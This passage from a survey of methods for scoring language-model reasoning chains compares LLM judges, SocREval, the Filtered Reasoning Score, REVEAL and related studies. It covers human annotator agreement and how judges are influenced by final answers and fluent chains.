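| SocREval without its own solution | 0.62 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.45 | 0.51 |

If each tie counts as half a correctly ordered pair, the averages mean that ROSCOE orders 63% of pairs correctly, plain GPT-4 70% and SocREval 79%. If anything, the comparison favors ROSCOE, because its figures come from whichever metric did best on each dataset. GPT-4 also has only five possible ratings, so many pairs of chains tie, and ties lower Somers' D.

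SocREval's advantage over plain GPT-4 is smaller for exact ratings. On average, it matched the experts' rating for 52% of chains, compared with 48% for the plain prompt. The average distance from the experts' rating fell from 0.91 to 0.68 points. The gain also varies across datasets, and on CosmosQA the three instructions together add only 0.03 to D.

The prompt's exact wording and choice of example matter little. When He and colleagues tried six versions of the full prompt and, separately, six different examples, the average D had a standard deviation of 0.01 in both cases.

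### Answer checking as an explanation

On GSM8K, most of the gain comes from having the judge write its own solution. Removing that instruction lowers D by 0.20, while removing the analysis lowers it by 0.01. The judge's solution acts as a reference, and giving ROSCOE an actual reference has a similar effect, raising its D from 0.32 to 0.81.

A scorer can check a solution's final answer. He et al. divided the GSM8K chains by whether the answer was right and plotted the ratings in each group. The experts gave mostly high ratings to chains with right answers and lower ratings to the others. Plain GPT-4 rated the chains with right answers well but rated those with wrong answers too highly, and SocREval greatly reduced this error.

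In one problem, Peter has $42 and spends $7 on a ticket and $7 on popcorn each time he goes to the cinema. The reasoning chain subtracts $14 for popcorn, divides the remaining $28 by 7, and concludes that he can go four times. Plain GPT-4 rated this chain 5, while the experts rated it 2. When GPT-4 was told to solve the problem first, it found that Peter can go three times and rated the chain 2.

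A judge can agree well with such ratings without reading the steps. Suppose experts give ratings of 5, 5, 5 and 4 to four chains with right answers, and 3, 2, 2 and 1 to four chains with wrong answers. A judge that looks only at the answers gives the first four a 5 and the others a 1. Of the 28 pairs of chains, 24 have different expert ratings. The judge orders 16 of these correctly and ties on the other eight, so D = 16/24 = 0.67, which is higher than plain GPT-4 achieves on GSM8K.

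The share of SocREval's 0.82 that comes from answer checking is unknown. The most direct test would be to correlate its scores with the experts' ratings on only the chains that reach the right answer. The SocREval paper only plots the ratings for these chains, in the main text and appendix, and gives no correlation. The experts rated most of these chains highly, which would leave little variation to detect.

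The results for separate types of error also leave open whether SocREval detects faulty reasoning or only wrong answers. Its rating has a D of 0.92 for missing steps on GSM8K, compared with 0.35 for the best ROSCOE metric. This matters because missing steps and incoherence are the error types in these chains most closely linked to the experts' overall ratings. But leaving out a step in a word problem often changes the answer, so a judge could detect many of these faults from the answer alone. Adding only a request for the judge's own solution raised D for missing steps from 0.66 to 0.86.

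SocREval's rating also has a D between 0.71 and 0.78 for coherency, commonsense, factuality and logical errors. A low rating is therefore good evidence of an error in a GSM8K chain, but it does not identify the error.

On ESNLI, where the answer is yes or no, having the judge write its own solution raises D only from 0.24 to 0.31, while having it write an analysis raises D to 0.58. One chain correctly accepts that two women are holding packages, but its explanation is about whether they are friends or family. An answer check would pass this chain, and only a judge that reads the explanation can mark it down. Answer checking is therefore a likely explanation for the gain on GSM8K but an unlikely one for the gain on ESNLI.

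### When the judge's own solution fails

The judge can make the same mistake as the chain. In another GSM8K problem, Blake runs back and forth on a 100-yard field 15 times, while Kelly mostly runs to the 40-yard line and back, 34 times. The chain ignores the return trips and concludes that the winner ran 140 yards farther. When GPT-4 was instructed only to write its own solution, it counted Blake's runs one way, miscalculated 2 × 40 × 34 as 1,360 instead of 2,720, and also got 140. It rated the chain 4, but the experts rated it 2. With all three instructions, GPT-4 got 280 and rated the chain 2.

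GPT-4 can also misjudge a reasoning chain after solving the problem correctly. One chain correctly calculates that Mike scores 4 points and then 25% more, for a total of 9. GPT-4 solved the problem the same way and got 9, but rated the chain 1.

GPT-4 may also have seen these public datasets during training. He et al. argue that SocREval's large improvement makes this less of a concern, since a judge already trained on the data would have had little room to improve. This argument is weak for GSM8K, because most of the improvement there appears when the prompt asks the judge to write a solution, which is when a memorised answer would help most.

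### Judges that should not grade the answer

Some newer judges have instructions that are nearly the opposite of SocREval's. *CALM* (2026) uses a judge that is instructed not to solve the problem itself or compare the chain with its own answer, but to decide whether the written derivation supports the stated answer. An answer that a chain merely asserts gets 10 out of 100 for completeness, so chain D, which states 56 without any working, would score poorly. However, an obvious answer may still influence a capable model's judgment despite these instructions.

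*OCR-MetaReasoning Benchmark* (2026), a test of reasoning about images that contain text, deletes the line with the final answer before the judge reads the chain. Its judge receives reference steps, so it is not reference-free. Deletion is more reliable than an instruction, but the answer may still appear elsewhere in the chain. If chain C ended with the separate line "Answer: 54", deleting that line would still leave "7 × 8 = 54".

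### The Filtered Reasoning Score

Pathak, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Filtered Reasoning Score*, give the judge the correct answer outright, so their score is not reference-free. They wanted to distinguish models with similar accuracy by the quality of their reasoning. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, rates each chain from 1 to 5 on faithfulness, coherence, utility and factuality. The ratings become one number between 0 and 1:

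reasoning score = average over the four criteria of (rating − 1)/4

Ratings of 2, 1, 1 and 5 give (0.25 + 0 + 0 + 1)/4 = 0.31.

The Filtered Reasoning Score rates only chains that a model is most confident in. The model writes 16 chains for each problem. For each chain, Pathak and colleagues average the probabilities of its least likely 10% of tokens, then keep the 10% of chains with the highest averages. The final score is the average reasoning score of a sample from these chains, on a scale from 0 to 100. It measures the reasoning a user would see if a system always showed the output the model was most sure of.

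To check the judge, ten people rated 500 chains on the same four criteria. Their 2,000 ratings had a rank correlation of 0.73 with the judge's, and 78% were within one point of the judge's, but two raters choosing numbers from 1 to 5 at random would be within one point of each other 52% of the time. The people also saw the correct answer, so they and the judge could agree partly because both marked down chains with wrong answers, as with SocREval. Only one person rated each chain, so the study has no measure of agreement between humans to compare with 0.73.

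### Four criteria that mostly measure two things

Pathak and colleagues averaged the ratings for each of 54 combinations of model and benchmark. The averages for faithfulness, coherence and utility correlated closely with one another, with rank correlations between 0.90 and 0.98. Factuality correlated less with the other three, at 0.35 to 0.61. Ranking the models by faithfulness alone gave almost the same order as using all four criteria, with a correlation of 0.994.

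The first three ratings are therefore nearly interchangeable for comparing models. Averaging all four gives three quarters of the weight to what those three have in common and one quarter to factuality. Knowing that one model is more coherent than another would add little to knowing that it is more faithful.

The overlap may arise because stronger models are better on all three criteria, or because the judge bases all three scores on one overall assessment. Overlapping instructions may also contribute. Pathak and colleagues base their criteria on Lee and Hockenmaier's survey but replace validity with faithfulness, which they define as internal consistency without unjustified leaps. The judge must lower the faithfulness score for "logical leaps without justification" and the coherence score for "missing connecting logic", which are nearly the same fault. Wrong calculations, the clearest failures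 of validity, count against utility.

These correlations do not show that the criteria agree on individual chains. Suppose half of one model's chains get 5 for faithfulness and 3 for utility, and the other half get 3 and 5. Half of a weaker model's chains get 3 and 1, and the other half get 1 and 3. Both criteria average 4 for the first model and 2 for the second, so the averages correlate perfectly, even though the criteria disagree about which of each model's chains are better. To show that separate ratings are useful for diagnosing chains, the researchers would have to compare each criterion with human labels for that criterion, but they pooled all four criteria in the correlation of 0.73.

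Another approach gives each criterion its own judge. *Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models* (2025) uses one judge for the final answer and four for different kinds of faults in the steps. Compared with human labels, the set of judges has an overall F1 of 0.93. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of a judge's positive verdicts that are right) and recall (the share of true cases that it finds). Using separate judges prevents one overall impression from determining all the ratings, although they can still make similar mistakes.

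### Differences between equally accurate models

Qwen2.5-Math-7B and a 7-billion-parameter model trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1 each solved 63.6% of the MATH problems, but their Filtered Reasoning Scores differ by 16.5 points. The two measures use different chains, so this gap does not show that the models' reasoning differs at equal accuracy. The accuracy figure comes from one chain per problem, in which the model always picks the most probable token, while the score comes from the model's confident chains. Averaged over all six benchmarks, these chains reached the right answer 77.1% of the time for the model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output and 49.8% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

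Microsoft's Phi-4-Reasoning provides better evidence that the score measures more than whether the answer is correct. Its confident chains were right 79.3% of the time, slightly more often than the DeepSeek-trained model's, but it scored 69.7 compared with the other model's 88.5. Pathak and colleagues attribute the lower score to chains that solve the problem and then repeat themselves. In one word problem, Frank reads a 249-page book in three days. The model correctly divides 249 by 3 to get 83 pages a day, then repeats phrases such as "I'll produce final answer" for about 8,600 characters. The judge gave this chain 2 for faithfulness, 1 for utility, 1 for coherence and 5 for factuality.

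The repetition is a fault, but it does not make the division wrong or weaken its support for the answer. A chain can therefore score low because it is badly written, even when its reasoning is correct. The repetition also explains the model's apparently high confidence, since repeated text is easy to predict.

A process reward model scored these chains the opposite way. Across all chains on four mathematics benchmarks, Math-Shepherd's reward model ranked Phi-4-Reasoning first of nine models, while the Filtered Reasoning Score ranked it eighth. Pathak and colleagues point out that each repeated line is valid on its own. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.15 but rose to 0.78 when the reward model scored just the last step of the confident chains, so much of the disagreement came from which chains each method scored.

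### When a chain makes judges accept wrong answers

A judge may need the steps to evaluate an argument, but reading them can also make a wrong answer more convincing. Tu, Ni and Bi (2026) measured this effect in *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*. Four models answered 500 questions from each of several datasets, writing a long chain of reasoning before each answer. A judge then saw the question and answer, with or without the chain, and was told to say "certain" if it was sure the answer was correct and "uncertain" otherwise.

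The next table shows the percentage of wrong answers that each judge accepted on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions such as when Toyota first came to the United States. The percentages are calculated from the published results.

| Judge | Qwen3-8B's answers, no chain | Qwen3-8B's answers, with chain | DeepSeek-V3.1's answers, no chain | DeepSeek-V3.1's answers, with chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
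| Qwen3-8B | 50% | 86% | 23% | 91% |
| GPT-4o | 30% | 29% | 17% | 87% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45% | 23% | 18% | 94% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29% | 8% | 12% | 63% |

Chains from Qwen3-8B, a small model, persuaded only the weak judge, while chains from the stronger DeepSeek-V3.1 persuaded all the judges. GPT-4o judged DeepSeek's answers correctly 88.0% of the time without the chain and 51.6% with it. Tu and colleagues suggest this is because DeepSeek's chains look plausible and well structured even when they lead to wrong answers, but they did not test this explanation separately.

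The share of wrong answers that Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted fell from 29% to 8%, but the share of correct answers it rejected rose from 9% to 44%. As a result, its balanced accuracy, which gives right and wrong answers equal weight, fell from 0.81 to 0.74. Its overall share of right verdicts still rose from 75.8% to 84.0%, because most of Qwen3-8B's answers were wrong and a stricter judge was therefore right more often.

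Easy datasets can hide the opposite problem, a judge that accepts almost every answer. Qwen3-8B answered 94% of GSM8K problems correctly. When the same model judged those answers, seeing the chains raised its share of right verdicts from 75.2% to 94.6%, but it then accepted 99% of the answers. On a set of 70 right and 70 wrong answers to MATH problems, the chains raised the share of wrong answers it accepted from 53% to 84%. GPT-4o accepted only 1% of the wrong answers without the chains and 9% with them, so a strong judge can still reject most wrong answers after seeing the chains when it can check the answers itself.

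Tu and colleagues also inserted four true but irrelevant statements, such as the number of bones in an adult skeleton, into Qwen3-8B's chains. The answers stayed the same, but GPT-4o's acceptance rate fell from 48.6% to 18.4% when the statements came first and to 39.2% when they came last. DeepSeek-V3.1 accepted only 1.0% of the answers when the statements came first, although 44.8% were correct. This shows that how smoothly a chain reads affects the judges' verdicts even when the answer doesn't change.

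The judges in these tests had to give a verdict without first writing an analysis. SocREval's results on ESNLI suggest that writing one could help, but Tu and colleagues did not test this. They also argue that a model that can't tell whether an answer is correct is unlikely to judge the reasoning reliably, because checking every step is usually harder than checking the result. If so, preventing judges from using the answer may make their scores reflect the reasoning more directly, but it would not make weak judges reliable.

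### Tests of newer models

In *RealMath-Eval*, Mao, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested whether newer judges can grade mathematics when given a reference solution and a step-by-step marking scheme. The judges graded 224 exam responses by secondary-school students and 224 solutions by language models. Experts had graded both sets.

| Judge | Students: same mark as the expert | Students: off by 2 points or more | Models: same mark as the expert | Models: off by 2 points or more |
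|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37.7% | 28.7% | 67.6% | 12.8% |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 37.9% | 26.3% | 57.8% | 17.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.9% | 41.1% | 51.6% | 26.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 25.9% | 48.7% | 37.4% | 43.4% |

On 50 of the student responses, a second human marker gave the same mark 82% of the time and never differed by two points or more, so the judges' errors do not come mainly from an ambiguous marking scheme. The judges also had the answer, so not knowing it cannot explain their errors. Mao and colleagues examined 64 large disagreements between Gemini 3 Pro and the experts. In 26, the two differed on how serious an error was, often because the judge gave partial credit that the scheme did not allow. In another 20, they differed on rigour, with the judge too lenient about logical gaps.

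Judges did better on solutions written by language models, which are what reasoning metrics usually score, but even the best judge was off by at least two points on about one in eight of them. Results on model-written solutions may be a poor guide to how well a judge would grade students' work.

Wang, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Jury*, tested judges on Hard2Verify without giving them a reference solution. Hard2Verify contains 200 model-written solutions to advanced competition problems, with steps labelled by people. They measured performance by balanced F1, the harmonic mean of the share of wrong steps a judge flags and the share of correct steps it accepts. GPT-5.4 scored 83.9, Claude Opus 4.6 73.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 69.5. Opus was usually right when it flagged a step, but it missed 37.5% of the wrong steps.

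Judges found more errors when they were combined. Three copies of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, reached 82.3 after discussing their findings, up from 69.3 for the best copy alone. The discussion cost $12.35 for all 200 solutions, compared with $79.13 for a single reading by Opus. Much of the benefit came from pooling what each judge found. Majority voting worked badly because the judges seldom flagged the same step. On DeltaBench, which has long chains on science, coding and general reasoning, the three copies reached only 61.5, so a high score on one set of chains does not guarantee a high score on another.

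Wang and colleagues also had a panel of four open models examine 1,920 chains that Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super wrote for the 2026 AIME. The panel found faults in 372 of the 384 chains with wrong answers (97%). Judges that can solve the problems could get much of this result just by checking the final answers. The panel also found faults in 505 of the 1,536 chains with right answers (33%), which answer checking alone would not produce. No human labelled these chains, so the 505 could be chains that reached the right answer through faulty reasoning, sound chains that the panel wrongly faulted, or a mixture.

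## REVEAL and the disagreement among human annotators

The panel of judges faulted 505 chains that had reached the right answer, and only human labels could show how many of them really contained an error. But people who label the same chain often disagree, so a score's measured accuracy depends on the annotators as well as on the score.

### Where annotators disagree

*A Chain-of-Thought Is as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Jacovi, Bitton and colleagues, 2024) introduced REVEAL, a dataset of labelled reasoning chains in which every sentence counts as one step. One step states that a windmill dunk is part of basketball, not hockey. The Wikipedia text supplied as evidence supported only the first half, so the whole step counted as unsupported, whereas the two halves would have got different labels as separate steps. Lee and Hockenmaier note that models pick up their formatting from their training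 examples, so the same splitting rule can produce large steps for one model and small steps for another.

Annotators also differ on what a writer may leave unsaid. Some REVEAL annotators assumed that a civil war happens within a single country, or that an animal with prey is a predator. Others wanted the evidence to include these facts.

A third difficulty is how to label a step that builds on an earlier error. Suppose a chain for the pencil problem reads "12 × 8 = 86; 5 × 8 = 40; 86 − 40 = 46". The subtraction is correct, but it uses the incorrect 86. REVEAL leaves the correctness of a logical step undefined if it comes after an incorrect one. That would exclude the subtraction, and also "5 × 8 = 40", which doesn't use the 86. *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025), a study of how models reason about familiar puzzles, has a separate label, "cascading error", for a step whose premise directly inherits an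 earlier mistake. Under that rule, the subtraction is an error but "5 × 8 = 40" is not. Two careful teams could therefore count different numbers of errors in the same chain.

### How REVEAL labels a chain

The main part of REVEAL has 704 questions, 1,002 chains and 3,360 steps. The questions come from four datasets: StrategyQA, MuSiQue (questions that combine two facts from Wikipedia), Sports Understanding (whether a sentence about an athlete is plausible) and Fermi (numerical estimates). GPT-3 and two Google models, Flan-PaLM-540B and Flan-UL2-20B, generated the chains.

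Annotators first mark whether a step is relevant to the question. They then decide whether it brings in outside facts, draws an inference, or does both. For a factual step, they read up to three Wikipedia paragraphs and say whether each fully supports the step, partly supports it, contradicts it or gives no support. For an inference, they judge whether it follows from the question and the earlier steps, assuming all outside facts are true.

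This assumption separates groundedness from validity. In one example, the question is whether California or Texas has more people. The chain's first step incorrectly gives Texas a population of 39.53 million. The chain then gives California 39.24 million and concludes that Texas has more people. This conclusion counts as logically correct because it follows from the stated figures.

Jacovi and colleagues split factual and logical labelling into separate tasks because the two kinds of judgement can interfere with each other. For each task, they collected five annotations per chain from a pool of 13 people, who also had to justify every label in writing. Each annotation of a step took five to ten minutes.

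Only 200 of the 1,002 chains passed on every step. Chains failed mainly on factual support: 77.3% had a step that the evidence did not fully support, while 18.5% had a logical error. Jacovi and colleagues checked 40 of the unsupported steps and found that 21 were true. In most of those cases, the evidence paragraphs were relevant, but connecting them to the step took further reasoning or knowledge.

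### Agreement in REVEAL

Jacovi and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Suppose two annotators each call 90% of steps correct. If they picked those steps at random, they would disagree on 18% of all steps (2 × 0.9 × 0.1). If they actually disagree on 10%, alpha is 1 − 0.10/0.18 = 0.44, even though they agree on 90% of steps.

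REVEAL's annotators reached an alpha of 0.49 for factual steps and 0.46 for logical ones. These values can't be compared directly with the average agreement of 90.7% between pairs of annotators in *PHANTOM RECALL*, which isn't corrected for chance. If nine tenths of the labels in *PHANTOM RECALL* were "no error", 90.7% agreement would correspond to an alpha of about 0.48.

People can agree more on what a step does than on whether it is correct. In *ReasoningFlow* (2026), annotators sorted the parts of a chain into eight types by role and reached an alpha above 0.8. However, they were authors of the paper and knew the scheme well.

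If fewer than three of the five annotators chose the same label for any step, REVEAL puts the whole chain in a separate collection called REVEAL-Open, which holds 224 chains, or 18% of the total. Jacovi and colleagues published all the individual labels but tested automatic scorers only on the other 82%, so their results leave out the hardest cases.

The remaining chains still contain steps on which annotators disagreed, because a three-to-two vote counts as agreement. Logical correctness has only two options, so five votes always give one of them at least three. A logical step could lack agreement only if some annotators didn't label its logical correctness, for example because they thought it stated a fact. This may be why REVEAL-Open has only 52 logical steps without agreement, compared with 199 factual ones.

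Jacovi and colleagues looked for the causes of these disputes. A step could have more than one.

| Source of difficulty | Factual steps | Logical steps |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge that only some annotators assumed | 26% | 15% |
| The line between partial support and no support | 24% | – |
| An unclear reference or standard | 13% | 31% |
| A calculation or unit conversion | – | 42% |
| A faulty inference in an earlier step | Under 1% | 29% |
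| Whether the step is relevant | – | 23% |

Some disagreements come from unclear references. For example, the claim that Jonathan Nolan directed "Westworld" could refer to the film or the television series. Clearer instructions might resolve some disagreements, and checking the calculations with a calculator could resolve many of those about arithmetic. Others have no single right answer, so a middling score for such a step may be accurate.

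### Entailment models on facts and on logic

REVEAL labels groundedness and validity separately, so one scorer can be tested on both. Jacovi and colleagues compared prompted language models with an entailment model, a version of Google's T5 language model trained on datasets of short factual claims. They report macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores for the two possible labels so that the rarer one counts equally.

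| Scorer | Factual support | Logical correctness | F1 on correct inferences | F1 on incorrect inferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5 entailment model | 88.4 | 47.3 | 57.6 | 37.1 |
| PaLM-2-L | 85.9 | 77.6 | 90.3 | 64.9 |
| Flan-PaLM-540B | 85.1 | 68.6 | 90.2 | 47.1 |
| GPT-3 | 81.4 | 59.4 | 86.7 | 32.2 |
| Flan-UL2-20B | 65.2 | 59.4 | 85.1 | 33.8 |

The entailment model is the best at checking a step against a paragraph, although it is much smaller than most of the others. It trails the prompted models by 12 to 30 points on logical correctness. About 80% of the inferences are correct, so a coin toss would score about 45, only slightly below the entailment model's 47.3.

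The last two columns show that the entailment model rejects too many correct inferences, while the prompted models accept too many incorrect ones. GPT-3 and Flan-UL2 do slightly worse than the entailment model on the incorrect inferences, so their lead on logical correctness comes entirely from the correct ones.

Jacovi and colleagues conclude that training on simple factual claims does not carry over to complex logic. The input may also have contributed, because their published template for this task gives the scorer the earlier steps but not the question. One chain consists of the statements that Yoan Moncada is a baseball player and that beating the buzzer is part of basketball, followed by "So the answer is no." The question was whether it is plausible that Moncada beat the buzzer, so the answer is correct. But without the question, the first two statements do not imply "no". A strict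 entailment model would have to reject that step, while a general language model might infer the question.

These results matter for ROSCOE's logical inference family and for two of ReCEval's correctness scores, which all use entailment models. Their checks that compare a claim with a source text, such as ROSCOE's Source-Consistency, should be more trustworthy than those that test whether a conclusion follows from its premises. ReCEval's own tests support this, since its strict score detected negated conclusions well but had a D of only 0.38 for arguments that ran in the wrong direction. Lee and Hockenmaier use REVEAL's results to argue more generally that a scorer that works for groundedness may not work for validity.

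This evidence is limited because ROSCOE and ReCEval use other entailment models and shorter inputs. F1 also depends on the cut-off for accepting a step, and a scorer that is too strict at one cut-off can still rank steps usefully.

A harder factual test required scorers to distinguish contradiction from lack of evidence. The T5 model scored 55.0, compared with 70.7 for PaLM-2-L. This comparison is unfair because the T5 model outputs only one number, for how likely the evidence is to imply the claim. But only 6% of the pairs of steps and paragraphs were contradictions. Jacovi and colleagues list detecting contradictions and judging logic as the main weaknesses of the scorers they tested.

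Results on REVEAL also favor scoring step by step. PaLM-2-L reached a macro-F1 of 61.9 when it judged a whole chain at once and 76.4 when a program combined its judgments of the separate steps. For GPT-3, the figures were 35.6 and 71.9.

### Sound steps that do not establish the answer

REVEAL counts a chain as correct if every step is correct. Chu, Damm and colleagues (2026), in *Locally Sound, Globally Insufficient*, show that a chain can meet this standard and still end in a wrong answer. In one example, a model had to say which film's director was born first, *Please Give* or *Moonstruck*. It correctly found that Norman Jewison directed *Moonstruck* and was born in 1926, and that Nicole Holofcener directed *Please Give* and was born in 1960. It noted that Jewison was born first, but answered "Please Give".

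Chu and colleagues define three yes-or-no properties of a reasoning chain. A chain is locally sound if the evidence and earlier steps support every step that contributes to the reasoning. It is aligned if it addresses the question that was asked. It is closed if its claims, if true, would establish the submitted answer. A response falls into the local-global gap if its chain is locally sound but misaligned, not closed, or both.

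A case can fall into the gap in three ways. The examples apply the definitions to the pencil problem, and the last column gives the number of cases in the study.

| Failure | Chain | Submitted answer | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path deviation: it answers another question | 5 × 8 = 40, so the shop sells 40 pencils | 40 | 51 |
| Incomplete reasoning: it stops too early | 12 − 5 = 7, so 7 boxes remain | 56 | 25 |
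| Answer decoupling: it ignores its own result | 12 − 5 = 7; 7 × 8 = 56 | 54 | 69 |

The second chain is incomplete because it omits the fact that a box holds 8 pencils, and annotators could not fill in a missing premise from the question or the evidence. They could accept an unstated inference if it followed directly from the chain, so Chain D, which repeats all the facts and then states 56 without showing the working, would probably pass.

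The study covers 2,598 responses to 866 questions that combine several facts. Two Qwen3 models from Alibaba and one Ministral model from Mistral generated the responses.

| | Aligned and closed | Not aligned or not closed |
|---|---|---|
| Every step sound | 1,914 (73.7%) | 145 (5.6%) |
| At least one unsound step | 371 (14.3%) | 168 (6.5%) |

The gap accounts for 7.0% of the chains whose steps were all sound and 46.3% of the responses that were not aligned or not closed. A perfect step scorer would accept all 145 cases, whether it averaged the step scores or used the lowest one.

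Chu and colleagues then tested five automatic detectors, each with a cut-off that rejected at most 5% of the 1,914 reliable chains. Three of them, RAGAS, VeriScore and AlignScore, are existing methods for checking claims against evidence. The fourth, the alignment judge, is OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna, which is given only the question and the chain. The fifth, the closure detector, is an entailment model.

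| Detector | Gap cases found | Chains with an unsound step found |
|---|---|---|
| RAGAS | 11.0% | 40.8% |
| VeriScore | 9.7% | 39.5% |
| AlignScore | 6.2% | 10.9% |
| Alignment judge | 42.1% | 51.8% |
| Closure detector | 42.8% | 13.7% |

The evidence checkers find few gap cases because those chains agree with the evidence. They also miss most chains with an unsound step. One likely reason is that all three average over claims or steps, which hides isolated errors.

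The closure detector belongs to the same family of T5 entailment models that did badly on logic in REVEAL. Here it only rates whether the chain implies the sentence "the answer to [the question] is [the submitted answer]". With this wording, it found 56.5% of the cases in which a model ignored its own result. Entailment models may therefore still be useful for checking whether a chain implies its final answer, even if they evaluate the earlier steps poorly.

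In 132 of the 145 gap cases (91%), the submitted answer was wrong, so anyone with the answer key would have caught them. The gap matters mainly to people who do not have the key and trust an answer because every step before it checks out.

When Chu and colleagues trained the three models on sound solutions, accuracy and the share of chains with only sound steps both rose, but the average share of responses in the gap also rose, from 5.4% to 10.4% or more. Some increase is expected, because only locally sound chains can fall into the gap and there were more of them after training. But the share of chains that were aligned and closed also fell, so this doesn't explain the whole increase. A training method designed to tie each answer to its chain kept the gap at 6.2% and raised accuracy further.

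### How the study's annotators worked

Two screeners first read 1,300 questions and kept the 866 for which the supplied evidence established a single answer. This prevented flawed questions from being mistaken for flawed reasoning, but it also means the percentages describe unusually well-posed questions.

Two of six annotators then labelled each response, and nobody saw more than one response to the same question. They judged the steps and the alignment before seeing the submitted answer, then judged closure with that answer in view. They saw the correct answer only at the end. This order makes it harder for a wrong answer to bias the labels on the steps. A seventh person settled disagreements. These are the agreement rates before that happened:

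| Judgement | Agreement | Alpha |
|---|---|---|
| Is this step sound? | 95.1% | 0.726 |
| Are all the steps sound? | 89.9% | 0.735 |
| Does the chain pursue the question? | 97.1% | 0.739 |
| Does the chain establish the submitted answer? | 97.7% | 0.797 |
| Is the answer correct? | 99.7% | 0.990 |

Agreement is much better than in REVEAL, perhaps because the evidence was known to be sufficient and the screening had removed unclear questions. It is still far lower for reasoning than for answers. The seventh annotator received 823 responses (31.7%). Annotators disagreed about whether a step was sound in 595 responses (22.9%), because a disagreement rate of only 4.9% per step adds up over a chain.

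Finding the faulty step was also harder than noticing that a chain had one. The annotators disagreed about at least one step in 595 responses, but they disagreed about whether the chain had any unsound step in only about 262. In the other 333 or so, both found the chain unsound but marked different sets of steps. The published rates imply that both found an error in about 531 responses, so they marked the same steps in fewer than 40% of these. Similarly, Yeadon and colleagues found that pairs of annotators agreed on the first wrong step in physics solutions 43% of the time.

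For their later experiments, Chu and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model, as a judge and gave it the correct answers. It agreed with the final human labels on whether all steps were sound for 97.3% of responses. It found 126 of the 145 gap cases and wrongly flagged 11 other responses. The 97.3% is not comparable to the 89.9% agreement between two humans, because a third person had reviewed the final labels. Reviewed labels contain fewer slips than one person's first attempt, so they are easier to match.

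### Comparing a judge with individual humans

*SpatialChain* (Sousa, Oliveira and colleagues, 2026) makes a fairer comparison. Its judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scores models' reasoning chains about where objects are in a picture. The judge is not reference-free, because it receives the correct answer and a list of the objects and their positions. It gives each chain three scores from 0 to 1, for the answer's correctness, the reasoning's faithfulness to the source and the reasoning's completeness.

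Six people scored 198 chains by the same rules, two people per chain, without seeing the judge's scores. The table's first three columns of figures are rank correlations from the study. The last column is calculated from the first of these.

| What they scored | Two humans | Judge and one human | Judge and both humans combined | Perfect scorer and one human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer correctness | 0.673 | 0.655 | 0.679 | 0.82 |
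| Faithfulness | 0.443 | 0.488 | 0.574 | 0.67 |
| Completeness | 0.416 | 0.551 | 0.643 | 0.64 |

The first two columns are comparable because both measure how well one rater matches another. The judge does about as well as a second human on answer correctness and slightly better on the two reasoning scores, where humans agree less.

Comparing the judge's 0.574 for faithfulness with the humans' 0.443 would exaggerate its lead, because combining two people's scores cancels some of their individual errors. If the combined score is a plain average, the expected correlation is

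judge with average = judge with one human × √(2 / (1 + correlation between humans))

For faithfulness, this gives 0.488 × √(2/1.443) = 0.57, which accounts for the whole increase.

The agreement between humans, which Sousa and colleagues call a ceiling for any rater, is a reasonable target but not a strict limit. If each person's score is the true quality plus an independent error, a scorer that always gave the true quality would correlate with one person at the square root of the correlation between two people. For faithfulness that is √0.443 ≈ 0.67, so a judge with a correlation of 0.488 still has room to improve.

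In *AlphaDiana* (2026), a model exceeded the supposed ceiling set by agreement among humans. GPT-5.6 Sol sorted 56 pieces of reasoning by function into six categories, such as planning and verification. It agreed with each of three annotators 75.0% of the time on average, while they agreed with one another 62.5% of the time. This can happen when annotators depart from the consensus in different ways and the model stays close to it. On a separate set, the two figures were nearly equal, at 67.2% and 67.7%.

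When annotators are inconsistent, a judge can easily match their level of agreement, so doing so is weak evidence that the judge is accurate. The questions in *SpatialChain* are almost all yes-or-no and the annotators saw the correct answer, yet their scores for answer correctness correlated at only 0.673. Chu and colleagues' annotators agreed almost perfectly on the same kind of judgement. The annotators in *SpatialChain* may have given partial credit differently, or trusted the picture over the official answer.

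Another difference is that only the humans looked at the picture. In 56 of the 198 cases, the judge scored faithfulness low and the humans scored it high. These chains mentioned fewer spatial relations than chains the judge scored highly. The judge could have treated this as an omission, while someone who could see the scene could find it reasonable.

A second judge, GPT-5.6, correlated with the first at 0.74 on faithfulness, well above the humans' agreement with each other or with the first judge. Both judges had the same instructions and the same list of objects, so they could make the same mistakes, and their agreement cannot replace a comparison with people.

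### What a fair validation reports

A fair validation reports the agreement between human annotators before anyone resolves their disagreements, because the resolution can favour the researchers. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), which studies whether models depend on their written reasoning, had two people label 500 cases. They disagreed on 13, and the researchers settled 12 in favour of the person whose label matched the study's own. The researchers disclose this and calculate that it could raise the reported agreement by at most 2.4 percentage points. The same rule could have had a much larger effect in Chu and colleagues' study, where 31.7% of responses needed such a decision. Researchers should also say how many cases they discarded, since a metric may perform worse on them.

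The errors should be ones that models made themselves, since results on inserted errors can be much better, as they were for ROSCOE.

Results should also be reported separately for chains with right answers and chains with wrong answers. In the earlier example, a judge that looked only at answers reached a Somers' D of 0.67 overall. Within each group, it gives every chain the same score, so its D is 0.

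| Study | Human agreement | Natural errors | Separate results by answer correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROSCOE | Not reported | Yes, and inserted ones | No |
| SocREval | None for the labels it reuses | Yes | Plots only |
| REVEAL | Alpha 0.49 and 0.46 | Yes | No |
| Local-global gap | Alpha 0.73 for steps | Yes | No |
| *SpatialChain* | Correlation 0.44 for faithfulness | Yes | No |
| Evidence Gain | Correlation about 0.74 | Yes | Right answers only |

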